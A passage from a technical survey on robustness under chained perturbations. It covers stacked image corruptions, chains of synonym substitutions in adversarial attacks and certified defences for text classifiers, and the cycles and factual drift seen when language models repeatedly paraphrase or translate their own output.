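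The same reasoning applies to every step of a chain, so the best achievable accuracy cannot rise. This holds if no step adds new information about the subject, such as another photograph of the same scene. The accuracy is an average over many pictures, so a second corruption may still happen to correct a particular mistake.

In practice, processing a picture first often helps. Turgeman and Tirer explain why with a model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. The classifier averages N training examples from each class and assigns a new point to the nearer average. Its error is approximately

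Q(√S / √((d/(2S) + 1)/N + d/(4S·N²) + 1))

where S measures how well separated the classes are and Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. With S = 4, d = 1,000 and N = 10, the error is about 30%. If we first reduce the data to 100 dimensions that keep the whole difference between the classes, it falls to about 10%. The best possible classifier has an error of 2.3% either way.

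The reduction removed variation that had nothing to do with the label, so ten examples per class were enough to estimate the averages more accurately. Turgeman and Tirer prove that such a reduction helps this classifier for any finite number of training examples, if both classes have equally many. They also note that processing can help an existing classifier by making its inputs more like its training data. So a rise in accuracy after sharpening or denoising a picture doesn't show that the corruption was reversible.

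### Chains of different corruptions

Applying blur, fog and JPEG compression in turn to a photograph usually produces an image that none of the three can produce alone at any setting. A set built from single corruptions therefore leaves that image out.

Some chains of different corruptions stay within a larger family. Li and colleagues show that Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast and translation remain resolvable when combined. Uniform fog also belongs to this family, because mixing a constant into every pixel only changes brightness and contrast. Patchy fog and the rounding in JPEG compression do not fit.

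Order can matter as well. Suppose we add random noise with a standard deviation of 20 to each pixel in a row, then blur the row with weights of a quarter, a half and a quarter. The blur reduces the noise's standard deviation to about 12. If we blur first and then add the noise, it stays at 20.

The number of possible chains grows quickly as corruptions are added. Three different types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark, in any order and each at any severity, give 341,250 combinations. Fixing one realistic order for each group of three reduces this to 56,875. *CURE* (2026) puts blur first, then noise, then JPEG compression, because the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise and the camera compresses the file last. Fog would come before all three because it lies between the scene and the lens.

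Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found an easily overlooked chain of corruptions. When they added the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise in the computer's memory, an image classifier trained on noisy pictures was right on 57% of pictures. It was right on 10% of the benchmark's published files, which have the same noise followed by light JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference.

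When one more mild corruption followed the noise, the noise-trained classifier's accuracy, averaged over all five severities, fell from 67.5% to 40.3%, and an ordinary classifier's fell from 40.3% to 36.6%. Most of the benefit of training on noise disappeared. These networks are old, but a threat model should still specify how images are saved.

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained networks on clean pictures and on six changes applied separately: lower contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. They then tested the networks on 160 chains of two to six changes, using handwritten characters, small photographs and faces.

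Accuracy was close to its ceiling on single changes and fell with each one added. It was still far above chance for chains of two, but rarely above chance for chains of five or six. Lost information can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy was also below the ceiling on chains of two that lose nothing, such as inverting the colours and rotating by 90 degrees. The networks had learned each change separately but did not fully handle the combination.

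A network with a separate module to undo each change generally did better, but someone had to specify which changes each picture contained, and the results varied widely between training runs. Mason and colleagues did not test people, so their experiment does not show which of the longer chains left the subject recognisable.

Recent benchmarks still test corruptions mostly one at a time. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about images under 133 settings of individual corruptions and other changes. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses 19 types at five severities, applied one at a time so that the cause of a changed answer is easier to identify. That is a good reason, but a high score on such a test is weak evidence about chains of corruptions.

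### How much corruption people tolerate

The calculations so far measure the size of a combined corruption, not whether the picture keeps its label. In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) set limits for eight corruptions experimentally. About 2,000 online participants viewed pictures for a fifth of a second each and said whether each one contained a car. For each corruption, the researchers collected five answers on each of 1,000 altered photographs, and the same number on the originals.

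The change is measured on a scale from 0, for no visible loss of quality, to 1, for a complete loss of visual information. The limit for a corruption is roughly the point at which people's accuracy became significantly worse than on the original images. The table gives six of these limits for ImageNet photographs and, where tested, for the much smaller CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Corruption | Limit, ImageNet | Limit, CIFAR-10 |
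|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | – |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | – |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Random colour changes | 0.48 | – |

The limits are high partly because the question is easy. A blurred outline is enough to recognise a car, but not to read its number plate. The limits also depend on the pictures, as the JPEG row shows, so a builder cannot apply limits from one dataset to another. Each limit depends on a statistical test, so smaller losses of accuracy may occur below it.

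None of the 13 classifiers tested met the resulting requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. One standard network's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 99.1% under Gaussian noise within the human limit.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 corruptions, 16 categories and 7,718 participants. For every corruption, people's accuracy fell slowly at first, then quickly after a turning point. The turning point depended on the type of corruption, but the curves were nearly the same across the four types of noise, and across five types of blur.

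Two corruptions can each be well below the turning point and together go past it. For repeated Gaussian blur, a builder can calculate the combined width, blur one picture by that width, measure the change and read people's expected accuracy off the curve. Mixed chains have no such curve because both studies used only single corruptions, so a builder would have to repeat the experiment on each chain. At 5,000 answers per chain, that is practical for a few common chains but not for tens of thousands.

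A picture that people can't label may still contain enough information for a classifier. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) reports that people were still 50–60% correct at a noise level where the tested networks were at chance (6.25%). Networks trained on a particular distortion, however, did better than people on that distortion. Shen and colleagues similarly found three networks that beat people on very heavy Gaussian noise. Excluding a picture from S(x) because people can't label it is therefore a decision about which errors count, and that decision should be part of the threat model.

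### Running a learned generator twice

A learned generator g has no formula for combining two corruptions into one. Applying it to a clean picture x with code z₁, and then to the result with code z₂, gives g(z₂, g(z₁, x)). There may be no single code z for which g(z, x) is the same picture.

The risk is greatest for a generator trained only on clean inputs, because its training data included none of its own output. Given a foggy picture, it might add a second layer of fog, treat the fog as part of the scene or produce something unlike any photograph. The prior network has the same problem, so the same latent radius could allow much larger changes on an unfamiliar input.

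Wong and Kolter's comparison of starting inputs gives only indirect evidence about repeated corruption, because the corrupted pictures used to train two of their generators came from the dataset, not from the generators themselves. Hao and colleagues train a network to imitate corruptions that have no simple formula, such as zoom blur. The network converts the picture and the corruption setting into lists of numbers, adds them and turns the sum back into a picture. Settings can therefore be combined inside the network, but two complete passes may not give the same result, because the second pass has to start from a finished picture.

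Gaussian blur would make a good first test, because a formula gives the correct result of applying it twice. One could train a generator on clean pictures and blurred versions with standard deviations up to 5, find the codes that imitate blurs of 3 and 4, and apply them one after the other. The result should match a real blur of 5. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the generator on chains of fog or frost, where no formula gives the correct result.

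For other corruptions, the builder can take each two-pass picture and search for a code that produces it directly from the source. If the search finds a close match within the latent radius, the one-step set already covers that chain. If the match needs a larger code, the chain has exceeded the limit by an amount that the code's size shows. If the search finds no close match at any size, the generator probably cannot make that kind of picture in one step, though a better search might still find a match.

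People should also label pictures after one, two and three passes, without seeing the source. Comparing these labels with those for real double corruptions would separate the generator's faults from damage that any chain would cause. If the generator does worse, the simplest remedy is to keep the source and make every alteration from it. If only the received input is available, the builder can add training pairs that go from a corrupted picture to a more corrupted one, which preserves the direction of the relation.

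## Limiting chains of word substitutions

The advice to keep the source and make every alteration from it also applies to text. Swapping a word for a synonym is the simplest way to reword a sentence, but replacing each synonym with another synonym can soon lead to a word with a different meaning. Researchers designing attacks and defences have dealt with this in several ways, and their choices determine which sentences a robustness claim covers.

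### An attack that starts each swap from the last

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that rewords a text until a classifier gives it the wrong label. The program starts with 60 altered copies. In each round it favours the copies that come closest to the wrong label, combines pairs of them by taking each word from one or the other at random, and makes one more word substitution in each result. It stops after at most 20 rounds.

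Each swap has three steps:

1. The program picks a word and finds its eight nearest neighbours among word embeddings, which researchers had adjusted so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart. It drops any neighbour more than 0.5 away.
2. A language model scores how well each candidate fits the surrounding words, and the program keeps the best four.
3. Of these, the program chooses the word that most increases the classifier's score for the wrong label.

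All three steps use the current text, which may already contain swaps, so the program can replace a word with a neighbour and later replace that neighbour with one of its own neighbours. Alzantot and colleagues allowed it to change at most 20% of the words in a film review, but a word that has changed five times still counts as one changed word, so the cap does not limit how far the final word can be from the original.

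The attack succeeded on 97% of the film reviews. Twenty volunteers labelled 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. So most rewordings kept their label, but this average does not distinguish words that changed once from words that changed repeatedly.

### A chain of near-synonyms

Suppose a favourable hotel review includes "The furniture is inexpensive", and a small synonym table lists these pairs, in which either word can replace the other: inexpensive–cheap, inexpensive–affordable, cheap–shoddy, cheap–stingy, affordable–reasonable, shoddy–poor, stingy–mean and reasonable–sensible.

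| Steps from "inexpensive" | Words first reached at this step |
|---|---|
| 1 | cheap, affordable |
| 2 | shoddy, stingy, reasonable |
| 3 | poor, mean, sensible |

The meaning changes at "cheap", which means "low in price" when paired with "inexpensive" and "badly made" when paired with "shoddy". The word "late" caused the same kind of change in the clinic example. A language model would probably reject "The furniture is stingy" but accept "The furniture is shoddy", because it checks whether a word fits the sentence, and a word that fits can still change the meaning.

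The attack also favors substitutions that change the review's meaning. It selects words that make the review seem negative, so it will choose "shoddy" over "reasonable". If the classifier then changes its label to "negative", the new label is correct, but the attack counts the change as a success.

### Distances in a thesaurus

Most words in a thesaurus are only a few steps apart. In *Topology of the conceptual network of language*, Motter, de Moura and colleagues linked two words if either appeared in the other's entry in an online English thesaurus. Their network had 30,244 words, with about 60 links per word.

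| Steps | Average number of words at this distance | Share of all words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 2,961 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19,762 | 65.3% |
| 4 | 7,205 | 23.8% |
| 5 | 222 | 0.7% |

The average distance between two words was 3.16 steps, and about three quarters of the vocabulary lay within three steps of a typical word. Motter and colleagues attribute the short distances to words with several meanings. For example, "universe" and "character" are two steps apart because both are linked to "nature".

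This thesaurus lists over 100 words in an average entry, so a stricter synonym table would give longer distances. Long chains can still connect nearly all words. *The large-scale structure of semantic networks* reports that the largest connected group contains more than 99% of the words in both Roget's Thesaurus and WordNet, a database of word meanings.

### Fixing the allowed words in advance

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) identified two problems with the original attack. Replacing the same word many times leads to what they call "semantic drift". The set of reachable texts is also hard to define, because one swap can allow or rule out another. A language model might, for instance, reject replacing "strong" with "powerful" in "a strong case" but accept it after "case" is replaced with "argument".

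They therefore fix the allowed words before the attack begins, using only the original sentence x. For the word xᵢ at position i, the allowed replacements are

S(x, i) = {w in N(xᵢ) : log P(window with w) ≥ log P(original window) − δ}

The parts of the rule are:

- **N(xᵢ)** contains the original word's eight nearest neighbours, within a distance limit. Neighbours of neighbours do not qualify unless they are also close to the original word.
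- **The window** is the word and up to W words on each side, all in their original form. Jia and colleagues use W = 6, which gives 13 words. Alzantot and colleagues had a slower language model and used W = 1, so it saw only three words.
- **P** is the probability that a language model gives to the window.
- **δ** is the largest drop in log probability that the rule allows. Jia and colleagues set it to 5. With natural logarithms, the original window can be at most e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely as the altered one.

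At each position, an attacker may keep the original word or choose any allowed substitute, so the perturbation set contains every combination. For film reviews, the median number of combinations is 10³¹. Even so, anyone can check whether a text belongs to the set by looking up each word in the list for its position, and the order of the swaps makes no difference.

In the hotel example, the rule allows "cheap" and "affordable" but not "shoddy" or "poor", however long the attack runs.

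Because the set of allowed words is fixed, Jia and colleagues could calculate the lowest and highest value that each number inside a network can take under any combination of them. They trained a network to keep these ranges narrow and proved that it labels at least 74.2% of test reviews correctly under every combination. The genetic attack reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, so its worst-case accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%. An ordinarily trained network scored 7.9% against the attack, although it was more accurate on unaltered reviews, with 89% compared with 81% for the specially trained network.

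A fixed set prevents chains, but a single swap can still distort the meaning. Jia and colleagues print altered reviews in which "wait till" has become "wait unless" and "badly written" has become "desperately written". The rule also checks each swap as if the other words were unchanged, so two swaps that pass separately may read badly together. And because it allows a swap at every position, small changes can add up across a sentence even though no word moves more than one step.

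Limiting the number of swaps addresses this second kind of accumulation. In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) measure robustness by the number of words that differ from the original, with a fixed list of candidates for each position. If the limit is small, a computer can test every version. A 100-word text with eight alternatives per word has 800 versions with one swap and 316,800 with two.

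In their tests on BERT, too, a search found failures that random samples mostly missed. An attack that changed 4.5 words on average succeeded on more than 89.7% of film reviews. Yet for more than 90% of reviews, BERT kept the right answer under most random substitutions.

### Giving connected words the same code

Another approach gives every word in a connected group the same code and shows the classifier only the codes. "Inexpensive", "cheap", "shoddy" and "poor" could all become code 17. No chain of swaps can then change the classifier's answer, because its input stays the same.

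Merging words connected by a chain of substitutions into one group also prevents a model from telling inexpensive furniture from poor furniture. Jia and colleagues tried this design on their 50,000-word table. Taking the transitive closure, as others have done with paraphrase labels, put 19,122 words in a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier that treats these four words as identical loses much of the information it needs. Most of the other words (24,389) had no neighbours, so merging had no effect on them.

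Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, studied the same trade-off for typing errors. Their attacker may make one error in each word by inserting, deleting or changing a letter, or by swapping two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. They want codes with two properties:

- **Stability:** all the altered versions of a sentence receive the same code, or one of only a few.
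- **Fidelity:** different sentences keep different codes, so that a classifier can still do its job.

Giving all words one code is perfectly stable but useless, while giving every word its own code preserves all distinctions but offers little protection.

Their example uses "at", "abet", "about", "aunt" and "abrupt". The typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt", so perfect stability requires the two words to share a code. The same reasoning extends to the rest of the group. A chain of single-letter errors leads from "at" to "aet", "abet", "abot" and "about". "At" and "about" share no typo, but each shares one with "abet", so all three need the same code.

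Jones and colleagues avoid this by weighing the two goals. The stability cost of a grouping counts how many codes each word's typos can produce, weighted by how common the word is. The fidelity cost measures how far each word is from the average of its group, also weighted by frequency. For two words with frequencies p and q, merging has a fidelity cost of

2pq / (p + q)

which is never more than twice the frequency of the rarer word. Merging a common word with a rare one is therefore cheap, while merging two common words is expensive.

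Suppose that "at" occurs 5 times in every thousand words, "about" twice and "abet" 0.01 times. When two words share a typo, the system gives it the code of the more common one. With the weights that Jones and colleagues chose, 0.7 for stability and 0.3 for fidelity, the costs are:

| Grouping | Extra stability cost | Fidelity cost | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 0 | 2.87 | 0.862 |
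| "at" with "abet", "about" alone | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.013 |
| Each word alone | 0.02 | 0 | 0.014 |

The best grouping breaks the chain at its rarest word. Typos of "abet" can still produce two different codes, but this hardly matters because the word is so rare.

Jones and colleagues tested both kinds of grouping with BERT on six language tasks. "Robust accuracy" in the table is the exact accuracy when an attacker picks the worst typos. They could not test plain BERT exhaustively, so the last column gives its accuracy against a limited search.

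| System | Accuracy without typos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2% | at most 6.6% |
| All connected words share a code | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Balanced groups | 76.1% | 71.3% |

Full merging nearly closes the gap between the two columns, but the balanced groups do better on both measures, so some instability is worth accepting if it preserves enough distinctions.

Jones and colleagues say that their method extends easily to synonyms, but the fidelity measure would need to change. It depends only on how common the words are, so merging "good" with "bad" lowers fidelity as much as merging "good" with a synonym as common as "bad". They mention that embeddings could represent the words instead. If those embeddings keep antonyms apart, merging "good" with "bad" would lower fidelity more.

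### Symmetric synonym tables and random swaps

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses chains of substitutions in its defence but guarantees robustness only to single steps. The defence uses randomised smoothing, which makes many copies of a text, replaces each word at random, labels every copy with a classifier and returns the most common label. This method works with any classifier, including BERT.

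SAFER uses two sets for each word. The synonym set contains the words an attacker may substitute, which are those whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original. The sampling set supplies the replacements used in SAFER's random copies of the text. It contains the K closest words among those connected to the original by a chain of synonyms, or all of them if there are fewer than K. The certificate covers only swaps to direct synonyms, although the random copies may contain words several steps along a chain.

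The certificate depends on how much the sampling sets of synonyms overlap. Suppose a text has three words that an attacker can swap, and each word's sampling set shares at least 95% of its members with that of any synonym. An attack can then change the share of copies with a given label by at most

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

One label may lose this much while another gains it, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 29 percentage points. With twenty such words, the required lead exceeds 100 points and no certificate is possible. Long texts therefore need almost complete overlap between sampling sets, and larger sets help to provide it. If the whole connected group fits in the sampling set, all its words have the same set, so swapping one for another has no effect, as if they shared a code.

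Larger sets also put more distant words into the copies. Ye and colleagues measured the effect on film reviews:

| K | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.5% | 65.6% |
| 50 | 88.5% | 77.3% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 81.2% |
| 250 | 84.8% | 80.0% |
| 1,000 | 67.5% | 65.1% |

At K = 1,000 the certified accuracy almost equals the ordinary accuracy, but both are low. The pattern resembles the one for typos, where losing some distinctions improves the guarantee but losing too many makes the classifier inaccurate. With BERT and the default K of 100, the certified accuracy was 87.35%.

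The calculation requires two synonyms to have sampling sets of the same size. Ye and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the synonym relation is symmetric. Synonyms then belong to the same connected group, so their sampling sets either both contain K words or both contain the whole group.

A cosine threshold gives a symmetric table because the cosine between two words is the same in either order. A list of nearest neighbours need not be symmetric. If three words lie on a line at 0, 1 and 1.5, the nearest neighbour of the first is the second, but the nearest neighbour of the second is the third. To use SAFER with a table of eight nearest neighbours, a builder should therefore add the missing reverse links or delete the one-way ones. Neither step makes words such as "tower" and "building" mean the same, since a building need not be a tower.

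### Comparing with the original or with the previous step

Researchers who use attack software often inherit this choice without noticing it. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, describe a library that rebuilds 16 published attacks from shared parts. Many of its checks have a setting called compare_against_original. If it is true, the program compares each candidate with the source, and otherwise with the text before the latest swap. Three of the recipes set it as follows:

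| Attack | Check | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Alzantot | Share of words changed, at most 20% | Original |
| Alzantot | Distance between swapped words, at most 0.5 | Previous step |
| Alzantot | Fit according to a language model | Previous step |
| TextFooler | Cosine between swapped words, at least 0.5 | Original |
| TextFooler | Similarity of the surrounding passage | Previous step |
| BAE | Similarity of the surrounding passage | Original |

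All three recipes also forbid changing the same word twice. The setting therefore doesn't affect the distance between swapped words, because the word before the swap is still the original one. The rule also means the library's version of the Alzantot attack cannot produce the chains that Jia and colleagues objected to.

For checks that cover several words, it still matters whether each new version is compared with the source or with the previous version. TextFooler requires an angular similarity of about 0.841 between the passage before and after a swap, so each swap can turn the embedding by about 29 degrees. These angles can add up, as they do for chained paraphrase labels, to as much as 86 degrees after three swaps. Comparing each version with the source would limit the total to about 29 degrees. The recipe also skips this check for texts shorter than 15 words.

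Comparing each new word with the original does not ensure that a text keeps its meaning if the similarity threshold is loose. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether altered texts kept the meaning of the originals, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. Texts from the Alzantot attack averaged 2.70, and texts from TextFooler 3.28. TextFooler compares each new word with the original, yet it turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

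The two studies asked different questions, so these ratings, though they look worse, are not directly comparable with the 92.3% agreement in the earlier study. A review's meaning can change while the review remains favourable, and a sentiment classifier only needs the label to stay the same. For labels that depend on particular facts, the stricter question of whether the meaning is preserved is more relevant. Neither study separates the effect of repeated swaps from that of bad single swaps.

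Morris and colleagues then used human judgements to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum cosine similarity for words from 0.5 to 0.9, required 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. Average ratings rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on three datasets of reviews. The attack's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points on the five datasets they tested, for example from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB film reviews.

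When the new limits were removed one at a time, the attacks' success rate rose again to between 53% and 87% without the word limit, but reached only 23% to 45% without the sentence limit. The word limit is therefore the better choice for someone with time to tune only one threshold by hand. Much of the vulnerability measured with earlier attacks came from altered texts that people did not accept as having the same meaning as the originals.

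### Word-level robustness in 2025 and 2026

Recent certified defences mostly keep the fixed one-step set of replacements. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) allows each original word to be replaced by one of its k nearest neighbours within a set distance, and *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) uses the same definition. Neither paper includes Jia and colleagues' language-model condition, so "cheap" has the same replacements in "cheap furniture" and "a cheap joke".

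Bouri and colleagues improved the proofs of robustness by limiting both how strongly a network reacts to a small change in its input and how quickly that reaction can vary. They report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a Yahoo dataset, about 23 percentage points higher than with the first limit alone. Their method covers LSTMs and CNNs, two older types of network, but not large language models.

They also point out that many certified defences assume the defender knows the attacker's synonym table, which is often unrealistic. If the defender's table lists only "cheap" and "affordable" for "inexpensive", the certificate does not cover an attacker whose table adds "budget". Ye and colleagues had left substitutions from outside the defender's table to future work in 2020.

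Attack research still builds on the genetic search. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a related earlier attack that takes the ten closest synonyms of each word and excludes any that are more than 0.5 away from the original word.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, apply randomised smoothing to large language models. Their system first trims the text to its most informative words, then makes many copies with some of those words replaced by synonyms. It groups the copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. They added the grouping partly because an earlier method let a language model fill in missing words without checking them, which "may introduce semantic drift".

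Keeping the largest group of copies removes scattered errors but does not compare the copies with the source. If most of the replacements for "cheap" are closer in meaning to "shoddy", the largest group may be the one whose meaning has changed.

The certificate covers any text that differs from the trimmed original in at most d words, whatever the new words are. This works without knowing the synonym table, but even d = 1 allows "The film was good" to become "The film was bad". A certificate for that sentence would guarantee the same label for both, which is the conflict that Tramèr and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Limiting the number of changes keeps a text close to its source only if each change must also preserve the meaning.

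## Running a paraphraser on its own output

A fixed list of allowed words can stop word-by-word chains, but it doesn't limit a language model that rewrites the whole text at once. If the model repeatedly paraphrases its own output, the text may move further from the source in every round or settle into a few wordings. Three groups of researchers have run such chains, and their results seem to conflict.

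### A cycle of two rounds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, gave eight language models English sentences written by people and had each model paraphrase its own output for 15 rounds. In each round, the model generated ten candidates, and the one it assigned the highest probability became the input for the next round.

From early on, each text closely resembled the one from two rounds before. A sentence about the filibuster, for example, alternated between "safeguard" and "protection", and between "In this way" and "In this manner".

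Wang and colleagues measure this with a 2-periodicity score:

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂) over rounds i = 3 to 15

Tᵢ is the text after i rounds, and T₀ is the source. The distance d is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). A chain that returns exactly to the text of two rounds earlier scores 1. In English, Llama-3-70B had the weakest cycle, scoring 0.60, while GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.86. In one test, a direct paraphrase had a distance of 0.68 from its input, so a score near 0.32 would mean that a text did not especially resemble the one from two rounds before.

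A model that returned its input unchanged would also score 1, so the score alone cannot show that the paraphrases cycle. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the texts from every pair of rounds. Texts from even rounds resembled each other, as did texts from odd rounds, but the two groups differed.

They then tried to break the cycle, using paragraphs instead of sentences:

| Change | Score before | Score after |
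|---|---|---|
| A longer prompt that asks for varied words and sentence structures | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Replacing words with synonyms after each round | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Randomly inserting or deleting words after each round | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Swapping the positions of words after each round | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The last three changes affected 5% of the text. The cycle also persisted when each round used one of four prompts chosen at random, and when the rounds alternated among four models. Raising the temperature, which controls how random the output is, made the texts differ more, but the cycle persisted up to 1.5. Higher settings produced nonsense. When the prompt also showed the previous version and asked for something different from both, the cycle lengthened to three rounds.

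Other tasks also show this pattern. Repeated translation between English and Chinese scored 0.87, and *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) reports cycles of two among computer programs that a language model repeatedly altered.

### Why the first step is different

At each step the model receives only the latest text. If it turns T₁₂ into T₁₃, and T₁₃ into something very close to T₁₂, it must assign both changes a high probability. This suggests that the relation is approximately symmetric among the texts the model generates.

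Wang and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for each word. A perplexity of 1 means certainty. Forward perplexity measures how predictable Tᵢ is from the previous text, Tᵢ₋₁, and reverse perplexity measures how predictable it is from the next text, Tᵢ₊₁. These correspond to the forward and backward likelihoods of a pair. Forward perplexity soon fell to a low level. In one test it reached 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 84% for each word or piece of a word. Reverse perplexity started high, then fell until it matched the forward value.

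It starts high because a person wrote the source. The original filibuster sentence had 51 senators "steamrolling the opposition", which by round 7 had become a majority "dominating the minority". A model that ranks the second phrase higher is unlikely to restore the first, just as the generator in the earlier example rarely turned "started" back into "commenced". After the first round, every text is one that the model itself ranked highly, so it can easily return to it.

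The embedding similarity between Tᵢ and the source T₀ followed the same pattern, dropping in the first round and then holding nearly steady, with a slight decline for most models. Models with stronger cycles also stayed closer to the source.

Forward and backward likelihoods are more symmetric on generated text than between human text and its paraphrases. If the deployed system receives human sentences, the measurements should start from human sentences too. Low perplexity in both directions doesn't show that two sentences entail each other, since a model could alternate just as predictably between "may cause drowsiness" and "causes drowsiness".

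### Facts lost over 100 rounds

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, looked at facts as well as wording. They had models translate English documents of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, 100 times. They measured factual loss with FActScore, which splits the new text into single claims and has another model check whether the original supports each one.

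The loss depended on the language and the model. For news articles, the average slope of the score with Llama-3.1-8B was −0.004 through French and −0.018 through Thai. With Mistral-7B, the slopes were −0.007 and −0.038. They are useful for ranking the chains, but they cannot be the average loss per round, because losing 0.038 every round would bring the score to zero by round 27.

Chains that mixed several languages and models lost facts about as fast as Mistral alone did when translating through Thai, with average slopes of −0.034 to −0.038. Each round of these chains contained three to five translations. After ten rounds, or 30 to 50 translations, the original text supported only 5.4% to 7.5% of the claims in the output, and after 100 rounds about 4%.

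In one article translated through Thai, a court originally fined a lorry driver because slabs fell from the lorry and wrote off a £50,000 car. By round 10, a bus received the fine, which was now $50,000. By round 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it.

FActScore does not detect dropped claims, so these figures reflect only distortion and invention. A chain that shortened a document to one true sentence would get a perfect score.

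Translation also passes the text through another language, which paraphrasing does not require, so Mohamed and colleagues ran a smaller test in which models repeatedly rephrased 30 news documents. The prompt told the models to keep all the original meaning, but both the wording and the facts moved away from the source. Llama's output degraded least, followed by Mistral's. A chain that mixed the two models did worse than either alone, and adding a third, Gemma, made it worse still. The wording changed quickly, while the factual loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off by round 100. Thirty documents are too few to be sure of the ranking, but the decline appeared in every set-up.

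Factual accuracy depended heavily on the sampling temperature. In translation through French at a temperature near zero, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level, but at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. In one example at the low temperature, the text after 100 rounds still reported that UEFA, European football's governing body, had fined two national associations after crowds booed the anthems. At 0.75, the text reported that the anthems themselves had been "deemed offensive". Stricter prompts, which told the model not to add, omit or change any detail, also reduced the loss of accuracy.

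### Chains that keep producing new sentences

Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied the same process with single sentences in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*. They call the chains "Markovian" because each output depends only on the prompt and the latest text. They took the first sentence of each of 450 documents and had four models rephrase it for 50 rounds. They ran each model with both greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, and sampling, which picks the next word at random in proportion to adjusted probabilities.

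With greedy decoding, repeated paraphrasing soon reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle. Starting from "We begin with a prologue", Qwen2.5-7B alternated between that sentence and "We start with a prologue". Llama-3.1-8B alternated between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue". Its first round had replaced "we" with a story, and the cycle never returned to the source sentence.

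Sampled chains behaved differently. Geng and colleagues extended the GPT-4o-mini chains to 500 rounds, with 150 starting sentences from each type of text:

| Measure | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct sentences in the first 50 rounds | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number of distinct sentences in all 500 rounds | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at least one new sentence in the last 50 rounds | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |
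| Chains with three or fewer distinct sentences in the last 50 rounds | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |

On average, more than two thirds of the rounds in these chains repeated an earlier sentence exactly, and a typical chain kept returning to a core of about ten sentences. Yet about two thirds or more of the chains were still producing new sentences after 450 rounds.

Longer starting sentences usually led to more variety, although the link was weak for film scripts. When Geng and colleagues used whole paragraphs, the full paragraph rarely repeated exactly, but individual sentences often did, and "Hooray for best friends!" stayed unchanged through all 50 rounds.

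### Why the results seem to conflict

| | Wang and colleagues | Mohamed and colleagues | Geng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Mainly sentences | Documents of 100–200 words | Mainly single sentences |
| Rounds | 15 | 100 | 50, or 500 in one test |
| Choice of output | Likeliest of ten samples | Each model's default settings | Greedy or sampled |
| Main measure | Resemblance to the text two rounds earlier | Wording, and claims that the original supports | Exact repeats |
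| Result | Cycle of two | Continuing loss | Short cycles if greedy, new sentences if sampled |

Much of the conflict comes from how the program chooses each output. Picking the likeliest of ten samples is close to greedy decoding, and greedy chains also cycle in the Markovian experiments. The translation chains also levelled off when the temperature was near zero. The three sets of experiments therefore agree fairly well about chains with little randomness.

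Whether a chain of paraphrases appears to repeat itself depends partly on the measure. Changing "mix" to "mixture" creates a new sentence if only exact repeats count, but it barely changes the edit distance and keeps every fact intact. Changing "lorry" to "bus" also alters few letters, but it makes a claim false. A chain can therefore score highly for periodicity, when that is measured by edit distance, while still producing new sentences and losing facts.

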